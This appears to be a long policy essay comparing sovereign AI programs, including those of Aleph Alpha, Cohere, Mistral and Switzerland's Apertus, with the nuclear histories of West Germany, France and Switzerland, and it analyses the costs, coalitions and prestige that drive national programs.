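In 1954, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer needed the allies' consent to rearm, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. A few years later his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, explored making them jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958. By 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the NPT, West Germany had little prospect of a bomb to give up.

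The treaty still caused an uproar in Germany. Adenauer, by then retired, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Strauss, now finance minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. Some conservatives objected to renouncing the bomb for good while the Soviet Union kept its own, but the nuclear industry had different complaints.

Siemens and AEG were just beginning to win orders for commercial reactors, in competition with Westinghouse and General Electric. Their managers expected international inspectors, some of them from communist countries, to see designs and processes that the companies wanted to keep secret. The nuclear powers would be exempt from inspection, so American competitors would not face the same risk. German companies also feared that the treaty would become an excuse to deny them fuel or block their exports.

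Negotiators settled most of these complaints one at a time. The final treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires that inspections not hamper economic development. Its preamble endorses using instruments at certain strategic points to check the flow of nuclear material. Engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre, led by the physicist Wolf Häfele, worked out this approach in detail. An inspector who measures what enters and leaves a plant needs to see much less of what happens inside it. In December 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspections, so that American companies would share the burden. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, kept its own inspectors under a 1973 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

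Willy Brandt's new government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, and West Germany ratified it in May 1975. The companies lost very little as a result. West Germany joined Britain and the Netherlands in an enrichment venture, Urenco, in 1970. Eight weeks after ratifying the treaty, it agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, over American objections.

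Industry was only one influence on the outcome. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which insisted on a German signature, and West Germany depended on American protection. The case also fits Solingen's theory only loosely, because export-minded companies were among the treaty's critics. But these companies did not need a bomb to make money, and they dropped most of their objections once the treaty no longer threatened their business. An AI company would find a similar settlement much harder to accept, because a ban on training frontier models would forbid the product it sells.

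### The rise of Aleph Alpha

Veterans of Apple and Deloitte founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 and promised AI that respected European values such as transparency. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that handled images and text in five languages. When ChatGPT appeared seven months later, German politicians wanted a German competitor, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious candidate. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, began meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently.

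In November 2023 Andrulis and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, announced together that the company, which had about 60 employees, had raised more than $500 million from backers including SAP and Bosch. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope he succeeded. The company's first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler, wondered whether the cover was a joke.

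The sum was less impressive than it sounded because only €110 million of it was equity. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the founder of the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets. The rest was revenue guarantees from investors. The German state contributed publicity and, later, some contracts.

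Being a national champion may have hurt the company. People familiar with its plans told Bergen that it turned down money from the American chipmaker Intel to concentrate on domestic investors, and that Andrulis focused on selling to German companies and agencies although some colleagues wanted to expand abroad. Andrulis later said, "we cannot disappoint our German partners". Between 90 and 95 percent of the company's business was in Germany. It forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but made just under €1 million.

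### Why Andrulis stopped

In late summer 2024, ten months after the announcement with Habeck, Aleph Alpha changed its strategy. Its main product would be PhariaAI, software that helps companies and government offices use AI models from any developer. The company would keep training language models but stop trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta. Along with PhariaAI, it released two models of its own with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then.

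"Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the growing cost of computing and the field's concentration in a few rich companies. At a conference that October, he added that the biggest of these, such as Google and Microsoft, did not need to earn a return on their models because they used them to strengthen their existing businesses, according to BeBeez's *It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia* (2024). A startup that sells only its model has to compete with companies that can afford to give theirs away.

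Andrulis was blunter after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. BeBeez quoted him as saying that the models people were celebrating six months earlier "are outdated and are worth zero". That is true of the price a developer can charge once customers can download a better model for free. An outdated model could still be useful as a country's fallback, but Aleph Alpha's customers were not paying for that.

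Andrulis had an interest in presenting a retreat as foresight. Bergen also reported slow decisions, product delays, customer complaints and the departure of senior staff, and Mistral, Aleph Alpha's French rival, was raising far more money at the time. A better-run company might have lasted longer, but it would still have faced the same prices.

Bergen describes disagreements among managers and investors but no decision by any ministry, and accounts of the change that followed mention no cabinet vote. The Decoder criticizes the German government for failing to act years earlier, when people called for a European alternative to GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT.

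Nothing public suggests that German ministers worked out what it would cost to keep Aleph Alpha in the frontier AI race and decided against it. If they had, letting the company leave without offering it anything to stay would count as restraint by the government. Aleph Alpha also avoided the slow failure that Leicht expects of national champions, probably because private backers were funding it.

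### From Lidl to Cohere

The Schwarz Group gained influence as Aleph Alpha struggled. It came to own more than 20 percent of the company, and in August 2025 a former head of Lidl's online business joined Andrulis as co-chief executive. Andrulis had given up the job by October and left the company early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own models, announced that they would merge. The deal valued the combined company at about $20 billion. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive one Cohere share for every nine they held. The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere keeps its name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. By mid-November the merger was "in the final stages of completion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys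 AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

The Schwarz Group committed €500 million to Cohere, and its cloud service, STACKIT, will host Cohere's systems. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that the group is also spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German data centre campus that could hold up to 100,000 AI chips. That is more than three times the 27,500 planned for Japan's Noetra. Schwarz is now in something like the position Andrulis envied, because it can use a model to attract customers to its cloud and does not need the model to make money by itself.

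Cohere is trying to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars in its latest funding round and says it wants models that compete with the best in the world, according to the German article *Cohere* (2026). The Canadian government is investing about €1 billion and the German government one euro.

Germany will get more than a symbolic stake in Cohere for its €1. NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* quotes a digital ministry spokesman as saying that the state will receive "specific governance guarantees", under which Cohere commits to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. None of the commitments he described obliges Cohere to train a frontier model. The ministry also plans to be an early large customer and to favour sovereign AI in public procurement.

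Ministers are considering a larger stake in the AI company Cohere. The 2027 budget contains a secret item of €4 billion for federal shareholdings, which earlier press reports had linked to buying shares in the uranium enrichment company Urenco. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* cites a Der Spiegel report, based on sources in parliament, that some of this money could go to Cohere instead.

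With Canadian money behind it, Cohere could grow into a frontier program backed by two states. But it has had trouble keeping pace with the leading American laboratories, and its Command models are designed to run on customers' own machines, so for now it belongs on the third rung of the ladder, among the smaller national models. As with Aleph Alpha's retreat, the companies decided first and the German government responded.

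### What a state controls

Nobody may sell nuclear weapons on the open market, so a country will not have any unless its government acts. If a government does nothing about AI, the country will still have whatever its companies find profitable to build. That could be a frontier model, as in the United States, or nothing near the frontier, as in Germany after 2024.

| What a program needs | Nuclear weapons program | Private AI company | What Germany has done |
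|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The state sets the budget | Investors decide, and the state can add a subsidy or buy shares | Agreed to invest one euro in Cohere, and may invest more |
| Customers | The state is the only lawful buyer | Companies and ministries choose among suppliers, and the state directs only its own procurement | Promised to favour sovereign AI |
| Laboratory | The state sets its task | The company can change its purpose | Obtained commitments on research in Germany |
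| Staff | The state can vet them and keep their work secret | They can leave for a rival, at home or abroad | Obtained commitments on jobs |
| Site and power | The state can use its own land and direct its power supply | The company needs permits and a grid connection | Can speed these up or refuse them |

A state can stop a private company much more easily than it can keep one going. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of Howard Lutnick's letter, but Habeck could not have ordered Aleph Alpha to train another large model. Ministers could have offered the company money, but not the researchers or fast management it lacked.

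The rule assumes that whoever decides counts all the benefits to the country, but a company does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program costs 10 and has a 0.3 chance of success. The chance of losing foreign access is 0.2, the loss if that happens is 100, and the program's other value is 20. The program's expected value to the country is 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 20) = 12, which is more than the cost, so it is worth building. If the company could earn only 15 from a successful model, its expected return is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is less than the cost, so it gives up.

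A subsidy of 5.5 would make up the difference. The rest of the country would gain 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 in expectation, so the state would have a net gain of 2. Suppose free rival models then force the company to cut its prices, so it can earn only 5 and its customers keep the other 10. The program is still worth 12 to the country, but the company's expected return falls to 1.5 and the subsidy it needs rises to 8.5. As good free models become more common, the state has to bear more of a national developer's costs.

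This assumes that the loss, *L*, stays the same, but free models also reduce it, and then the program may not be worth building at all. So Andrulis's decision does not prove that Germany gave up something valuable. It was right for the company at the prices it faced. Whether it was right for Germany depends on an estimate of *pL* that neither he nor, so far as anyone knows, the government had made.

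Conversely, a company will build a model its country does not need if investors are willing to pay for it, and a government that wanted restraint would have to intervene. Private ownership favours neither restraint nor development, but it makes a state's inaction weak evidence of what the state wants.

### Who gains from a national program

Nvidia has promoted sovereign AI more persistently than any government. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs it and that building a model in the national language was "not that costly". ICTworks, a blog on technology and development, lists seven more countries where he has repeated the message and argues that the message is a way to sell chips to governments. At Davos in January 2026, he said every country should treat AI as infrastructure, like electricity and roads (Computer Weekly, *Davos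 2026*, 2026).

The blog is plainly hostile, but nobody disputes that Nvidia gains when governments buy chips, and Nvidia has also invested in Cohere. Nvidia has a strong reason to want data centres everywhere but only a moderate one to want national frontier models, because it can sell the same chips to an American cloud company in Frankfurt as to a German laboratory.

European AI companies want contracts and capital. On 18 November, 59 founders and scientists from all 27 EU member states published an open letter, *An Urgent Call*, asking European leaders for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. They warned that anything left out of the current negotiations will not exist before 2035. Signatories included the heads of DeepL, ElevenLabs and Lovable, the founder of the cloud company OVHcloud, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion.

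According to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026), the signatories made five demands: simpler rules, more growth capital, an allocation for AI in the next EU budget, jointly funded research institutes, and published targets that leaders would review every year. They wrote that Europe cannot win "a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets", but named no sum. They also wanted governments to be early customers and current EU technology budgets to favour European providers, which would benefit several of the companies whose chiefs signed.

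The five demands do not include a European frontier model, which makes sense given who signed. DeepL sells translation and ElevenLabs sells synthetic speech, and both do well with specialised models. Lovable's software-making tool is built on American models, so a state program that pushed the company towards a weaker European model would harm it.

Industrial users have the most mixed interests, because they want a local supplier to exist but also want to be free to use something better. SAP invested in Aleph Alpha in 2023, then agreed in 2025 to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector. BMW arranged that year to use Alibaba's models in cars for the Chinese market. Even the government of Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, ran part of its PhariaAI system on a model from Mistral.

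On 3 December 2026 Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced in Paris that eight large European companies would work together on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. BMW, Siemens and Mistral will develop models for designing and testing vehicles, and Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on lower-emission aircraft (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens will create chip design centres. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

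The French presidency, which hosted the event, estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030 to 2035. The companies' own commitments are much vaguer. Only one project, a plan by Mistral and ASML to build computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models", comes near a frontier program. The others would give manufacturers tools for their own engineering, much as Noetra would in Japan.

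Finance ministries usually resist this kind of spending, as Britain's economic ministers did over the enrichment plant in 1946. The German finance ministry approved the one-euro stake in Cohere, which gives the digital ministry some influence at almost no cost to the budget. A request for a billion euros would be harder to get approved and would compete with defence, pensions and Urenco for money.

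People who oppose data centres are the least predictable part of the coalition. They object to the centres' demand for land, electricity and water, which a paper from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, published for the Davos meeting, calls critical constraints on AI infrastructure. They can win, as they did at Zeewolde in the Netherlands, where Meta abandoned a very large data centre in 2022 after local opposition became a national dispute. But a German model could be trained abroad, and an American company serving German customers may want to build in Germany too. Opponents can therefore raise *C* for a national program without opposing the program itself, and they may delay its foreign rivals just as much.

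This coalition would support more chips, more contracts for European companies and more specialised models, but very few of its members would gain enough from a German frontier model to pay for one. Nuclear weapons had stronger support inside government because soldiers and state laboratories stood to gain budgets and prestige from them. Germany's armed forces have so far not been prominent in the debate over sovereign AI, though Cohere lists defence among the industries it serves.

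### Does openness to trade favour buying or building?

Solingen's theory can support opposite predictions for AI. Companies in an export-dependent economy need the best tools at the lowest price, so they may resist any program that steers them towards an inferior national model. They may also demand a national AI industry, because they see AI as the next thing to export or as something their other exports will depend on.

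The evidence for buying comes mostly from how companies spend their own money. SAP and BMW chose foreign models where those suited their customers better, and Andrulis stopped competing when his backers would not fund a race he expected to lose.

There is more evidence for building when governments and large exporters invest together. South Korea and Japan, both trading economies, have two of the biggest public AI efforts outside the United States and China. ASML, which sells nearly all its machines abroad, led a $2 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025 (Goldman 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). At least seven of the eight companies in Paris depend heavily on exports.

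Sanctions keep advanced chips from the most inward-looking states, such as North Korea and Iran. These states can't build frontier models, so we can't infer their preferences from the fact that they have none. Solingen's nuclear argument relies on comparing inward-looking states with states open to trade, and that comparison is not available for AI. At most, the cases show that openness to trade does not stop a government from starting a national program.

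Her theory predicts restraint in the nuclear case because trading partners punish states that seek the bomb. No trading partner currently punishes a state for training a model, and American chip companies help by supplying the hardware. An exporters' coalition has therefore lost its main reason to oppose the program. It can still object that money spent on a national model can't be spent on something else, but that objection is much weaker when a retailer is willing to pay part of the bill.

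Openness seems to affect what kind of AI program a country has more than whether it has one. Aleph Alpha's successor has a Canadian parent, an American chip supplier among its shareholders and customers on two continents. Noetra is aimed at Japan's manufacturers. An inward-looking government would be more likely to insist on domestic ownership and force its own offices to use the resulting AI. Berlin's plan to favour sovereign AI in procurement moves somewhat in that direction, and it will cost German ministries more as the frontier premium grows.

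At the Paris conference, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave another reason for building. She said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest where the risks of dependency are greatest. In Solingen's account, outward-looking leaders forgo the bomb to keep their place in an open world economy. If the countries that sell AI cut off access, as Washington did for eighteen days in June, those leaders have less to protect by not building their own. Their exporters may then ask for a national model so they can keep trading.

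## France and Switzerland: national standing through having or forgoing

An exporter will support a national AI model if it helps sales, but a president may want one because it raises the country's rank. France built nuclear weapons partly for prestige. Switzerland considered building them at about the same time but slowly gave up the idea. Both countries now have their own language models. President Emmanuel Macron cites France's as proof that the country belongs among the AI powers, while the universities that developed Switzerland's have not tried to match the biggest companies.

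### How a weapon gains or loses prestige

Scott Sagan's norms model starts from the observation that governments acquire some things because they think a modern state should have them. One of his examples is a poor country's national airline. Nuclear weapons can have the same appeal, but Sagan thinks the NPT changed ideas about what a modern state should have. In the 1960s a state gained prestige by joining the "nuclear club", and by the 1990s it gained more by belonging to the treaty.

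Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and agreed three years later to join the NPT without them. Sagan argues that the treaty helped, because a nuclear Ukraine would have resembled Iraq or North Korea, rather than France or China as it would have without the treaty. In his account, the treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten joint economic penalties, and it let Ukrainians accept American money for dismantling the weapons as help with a treaty commitment, when it might otherwise have looked like a sale. Russia's later invasions have made Ukraine a much less attractive example to follow.

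Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) describes three ways a norm can keep leaders from seeking nuclear weapons. They may be persuaded that the weapons are a bad idea, they may still want them but expect disapproval, or they may copy countries they admire. A government that only fears disapproval could reverse its decision once the disapproval fades.

Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders ever want a bomb. Those who do, he argues, see their nation as naturally opposed to a rival and at least its equal, and they feel both fear and pride. If he is right, a norm against nuclear weapons easily restrains most governments because their leaders have little desire for the weapons, but it does much less to restrain the few leaders who want them badly.

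In the rule, prestige is part of *V*, and a norm can make it negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has a 0.3 chance of success, that *pL* is 5, that its practical value is 10, and that cost and penalties come to 8. Without prestige the program is worth 0.3 × (5 + 10) = 4.5, which is less than 8, so the state does not build. If success also brings 15 in prestige, the program is worth 0.3 × (5 + 25) = 9 and the state builds. If a norm turns that prestige into an equal amount of disgrace, the program is worth 0. The rule understates prestige because a government can gain some of it by announcing a program, long before anyone knows whether the program will work.

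### The French bomb

French officials linked atomic energy to national standing early on. The stated purpose of a 1951 five-year plan was to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years' time. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France approved secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry began paying for a prototype the following May. The Suez crisis of 1956, to which many accounts trace the French bomb, probably strengthened support for the existing program. Soviet threats and American economic pressure forced France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt, even though Britain already had nuclear weapons.

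Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, spoke of the bomb mostly in terms of independence. When France tested its first bomb in February 1960, he sent the message "Hurrah for France!" A strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, and de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

Sagan supports the prestige explanation by comparing France with West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. These countries also faced the Soviet Union and had no better reason than France to trust American protection, yet none of them built a bomb. The comparison is suggestive, but West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and several of the others had far less money and industry than France.

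Farago (2025) argues in *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* that norms and domestic politics reflect underlying security concerns. The French case gives him some support. Mendès France made his decision two months after the Western allies agreed to let West Germany rearm, and in 1959 de Gaulle asked Dwight Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities for Berlin, Brussels and Paris. Germany had occupied France less than twenty years earlier, which gave French leaders reason to want both the safety and the rank that a bomb offered.

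The French weapons program also led to an early attempt at sovereign computing. In the mid-1960s Washington blocked sales of powerful American computers that French scientists wanted for designing a hydrogen bomb. De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a national champion, CII, to build French machines. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 and has been a thermonuclear power ever since. CII, however, had to compete with each new IBM computer and never caught up. In 1975 the government arranged for it to merge with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

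### The Swiss bomb that stayed on paper

Swiss officers began asking for nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, after NATO included small battlefield nuclear weapons in its plans, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019). The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 made them more insistent. In 1957 the air force commander, Etienne Primault, imagined Swiss aircraft dropping atomic bombs on Moscow. On 11 July 1958 the government declared that the army must have the most effective weapons for preserving Swiss independence and neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons.

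The government's private position was more cautious. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), which the historian Jürg Stüssi-Lauterburg wrote from official files, quotes the foreign ministry's chief lawyer telling the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the three existing nuclear powers could no longer keep their monopoly. In April 1962 voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 to 286,895. The next year they also rejected a proposal that would have required a referendum before the army could acquire them.

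Money and a scandal over aircraft did more to stop the program. In November 1963 planners estimated that a uranium bomb would cost 720 million francs over 35 years and a plutonium bomb 2.1 billion over 27. The following April the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs for 100 French Mirage fighters, which it had bought for 871 million. Parliament investigated, concluded that the government had misled it, and cut the order to 57 aircraft. Both Primault and the chief of the general staff left their posts. On the day of the Mirage request, the general staff had also asked for 20 million francs for nuclear research, but the government gave it only one expert.

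Swiss planners returned in 1968 with a scheme for 400 warheads within fifteen years that would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year. The defence minister, Nello Celio, was sceptical and rejected a secret committee to coordinate the work. He then moved to the finance ministry, which refused 1.5 million francs for enrichment research. Switzerland signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1977.

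A small working committee kept studying nuclear weapons so that Switzerland could remain a "threshold" state, able to build them if the treaty collapsed. It met 27 times in nearly twenty years and had a budget of about 68,000 francs for 1970 to 1972. By the 1980s its members doubted its purpose, and their doubts grew after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985. The committee voted to dissolve itself, and the government closed it in 1988.

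Stüssi-Lauterburg calls the Mirage affair the decisive turn, and most of his other reasons also concern money, democratic control and the threat. In his account, the NPT mattered mainly because it made a German bomb, which Swiss officials had feared, less likely. Celio thought it would be wrong to sign without getting something in return, so he seems to have seen signing as a concession rather than an honour. Norms may have had more influence by the 1980s, when officials came to regard a Swiss bomb as a matter for historians. The account may understate the influence of norms, because government files record budgets better than what ministers had come to find embarrassing. Even so, cost and a reduced threat explain most of the Swiss decision.

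### Macron and Mistral

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), Macron has made the company the standard-bearer of French innovation. In a video quoted in Focus.ua's *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*, he called it one of the world's few developers of frontier models and said that France and Canada stood out among countries other than the United States and China. In December he told a Paris conference that Europeans wanted to win the AI race and could, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

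The company has become wary of this attention. In November an interviewer in California introduced Mistral as something like Macron's personal project and asked its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, whether it would be as welcome if Marine Le Pen's party won the presidency next spring. Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron* (2026) reports that Mensch rejected the description. He granted that Macron's support had been "very useful" and compared it to the American president's promotion of American technology. France kept its bomb through several changes of government, and the Socialists accepted it in the late 1970s after years of opposition. Nobody yet knows whether French pride in Mistral will also outlast changes of government.

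In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company calls this the largest equity round by any European technology company. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part. But Samsung Electronics led the round, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026), and Nvidia also invested. The round was about a ninth the size of the one Anthropic raised in February. The French state promotes Mistral, holds shares in it and is its customer, whereas it owned the bomb outright.

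Mistral has also worked since 2025 with Helsing, a German defence company, on AI for weapons systems. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, which designed the French bomb.

France made its own plutonium, but Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia. It trained its newest large model, the open-weight Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of them in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). That is just over a third of the number South Korea plans to buy. France can import such chips without a licence only while the current US enforcement policy lasts.

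IO+ calls Large 4, released on 6 October, a frontier model. It reports that the model scored 42 percent on a test of locating things in images, against 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that it beat Astra on legal and financial tests. But the article is promotional, and it gives no rival's score to compare with Large 4's 41 percent on a demanding test of computer work. It lists Large 4 at $4.18 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) and Astra at $40. The price gap is a rough sign that the two are not interchangeable, since few customers would otherwise pay almost ten times as much for Astra.

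Mistral's average price is close to those of leading Chinese open-weight models. If its models are also similar in quality, they are about four months behind the best closed models, based on the average gap Epoch AI measured for open-weight models this year. That estimate may be generous, because in August, before Mistral released Large 4, South Korea's science ministry claimed that a Korean startup had the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis index. That would mean Mistral's models at the time scored lower.

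De Gaulle could not have claimed a bomb that France did not have, because the other powers would have noticed that France had not tested one. No comparable test shows whether a language model is at the frontier, so Macron can call Mistral a frontier developer and nobody can conclusively prove him wrong. A state can therefore gain considerable standing from a model some way behind the best. This makes national AI projects more common, but it may also reduce the pressure to fund a true frontier program, alone or in a joint European laboratory.

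### Apertus

Switzerland's model, Apertus, comes from its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. The name is Latin for "open", and the team published the parameters, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

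The Apertus project's data rules are unusual. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away. The Apertus team followed these instructions as they stood in January 2025 and also removed the same sites' text from collections made in earlier years, before many owners had objected. It filtered out toxic and personal material. During training, it used a method that excludes some tokens from the model's learning signal, which makes it harder for the model to memorize a passage word for word. The team found that this worked even when the model had seen a text 128 times.

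The cost was small by industry standards. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the project used over 10 million chip-hours, a total shared with research on other models and enough to run 4,096 chips for about a hundred days. Electricity alone cost more than a million francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*, which also says Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the United States restricted exports. A critic quoted in SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* put the bill at ten million francs and called the result "a modern art performance". In the same article, an AI expert replied that the model would be useful within two or three years.

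Opinions of Apertus were mixed after a year. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. The team had not set out to compete with the leading companies' budgets, as The Decoder noted at the launch in *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model*. The Swiss AI Initiative's website for the model, *Apertus*, advertises it as a "Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI".

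The Swiss announced that they would stay out of the race, but their project is not an example of restraint, because it uses all the capacity it has. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi, said this autumn that Apertus 2.0 would be the largest model Switzerland's own infrastructure could train (Blick's *Apertus 2.0*). Schlag also said that access to foreign models was not guaranteed, and Blick cites the June cut-off as a prominent example of a political ban.

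The Swiss government could buy more capacity, though. By a rough calculation, the 1968 plan for 400 warheads would have cost up to about 0.2 percent of national income a year. The same share today would be nearly two billion francs, and two years of that spending would pay for something like South Korea's frontier program. Ministers have announced no decision against spending that much, and they may never have discussed it. Universities made the decision instead, just as others outside the government did in Germany, so the absence of a Swiss frontier program is weak evidence of what the government wants.

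Apertus's developers did forgo training on text whose owners had refused permission. They can fairly claim to have set a standard that richer developers do not meet. They describe Apertus as the leading fully open model, a category that the largest companies have mostly stayed out of. A small country can gain standing by abstaining in this way, and it costs far less than competing on capability. But the abstention concerns data, so a trillion-parameter Swiss model could follow the same rules.

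### Could forgoing a frontier model bring prestige?

Governments now boast of having AI models, and none has won much admiration for announcing that it would not train one. South Korea's ministry counts the countries that appear on lists of notable models, and Macron names the countries he thinks matter. The blogger Kelvin Chau complains in *Sovereign AI* (2026) that smaller states are being nudged towards "prestige projects and symbolic autonomy".

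The norm against nuclear weapons developed after people had seen the harm these weapons do. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public anger about fallout helped bring about the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The reaction to France's own tests shows how far opinion moved. When Jacques Chirac resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, there were riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. He stopped early the next year, and France signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI has had alarming incidents, but none has shown the whole world how much destruction a frontier model can cause.

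Some of the people building these models have begun to ask for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. The same month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

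Scientists helped start the norm against nuclear weapons with a similar appeal. In April 1957, eighteen leading West German physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared that a small country like theirs would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons, and they refused to help make any. But they were asking their own country to go without something it did not have. Amodei and Altman run two of the companies furthest ahead, and a slowdown that kept everyone in place would keep them ahead. A French minister could reasonably see their appeal as a rule written by the winners, much as Franz Josef Strauss saw the NPT.

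That objection is strong but not decisive, because states that already had nuclear weapons wrote the NPT, and most of the world joined it anyway. In return, they offered benefits including access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. The AI companies have so far offered other countries nothing similar, and no government backs the draft treaties that propose such a bargain. Sagan also stresses that norms spread when powerful states adopt them, as the norm against the slave trade did once the British navy enforced it. But Donald Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI, and his government is promoting American models abroad.

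The norm the chief executives propose is also about how to build AI, not whether to build it. Macron wants something similar. In the video quoted by Focus.ua, he said AI should pass an audit and certification before release, "roughly as we do for toys". A country could meet that standard and still train the most powerful model in the world, as long as it tested the model before releasing it.

A slowdown by the leaders alone could even encourage national programs. It would raise *s* under the rule, because a slower-moving frontier is easier to reach. Suppose Mistral is four months behind and the American companies pause for six. If Mistral could maintain its pace without newer American models to learn from, it would catch up before the pause ended, and Macron's description of it would become true.

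## Europe's joint laboratory and the $500 billion proposal: what cost rules out

France built its bomb alone, but it had first planned to share the work. In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy (Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani) secretly agreed to develop modern weapons together, including nuclear ones. In Rome the following April, they agreed that France and West Germany would each pay 45 percent of the cost of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in southern France, and Italy would pay 10 percent.

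The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik a month before the first agreement. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to New York, and all three governments wondered whether the United States would still fight for them. France needed money. West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons covered only its own soil, and this plant would be in France. Italy did not want the other two to go ahead without it.

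Charles de Gaulle returned to power on 1 June 1958 and ended the nuclear cooperation within weeks. He wanted a weapon that only France controlled, and he did not want West Germany to have a share in one. France could also manage without its partners, because it already had reactors making plutonium and the previous government had ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. France later built Pierrelatte alone, at a cost several times the early estimates.

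### What a bomb cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $2 billion and took about 0.4 percent of American national income in its most expensive year. It had to pay for several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work, an expense later programs could avoid. In 1967 a United Nations expert group estimated that a modest force of bombers, missiles and a hundred plutonium warheads would cost $1.7 billion over ten years, or a little over 0.1 percent of West Germany's national income each year.

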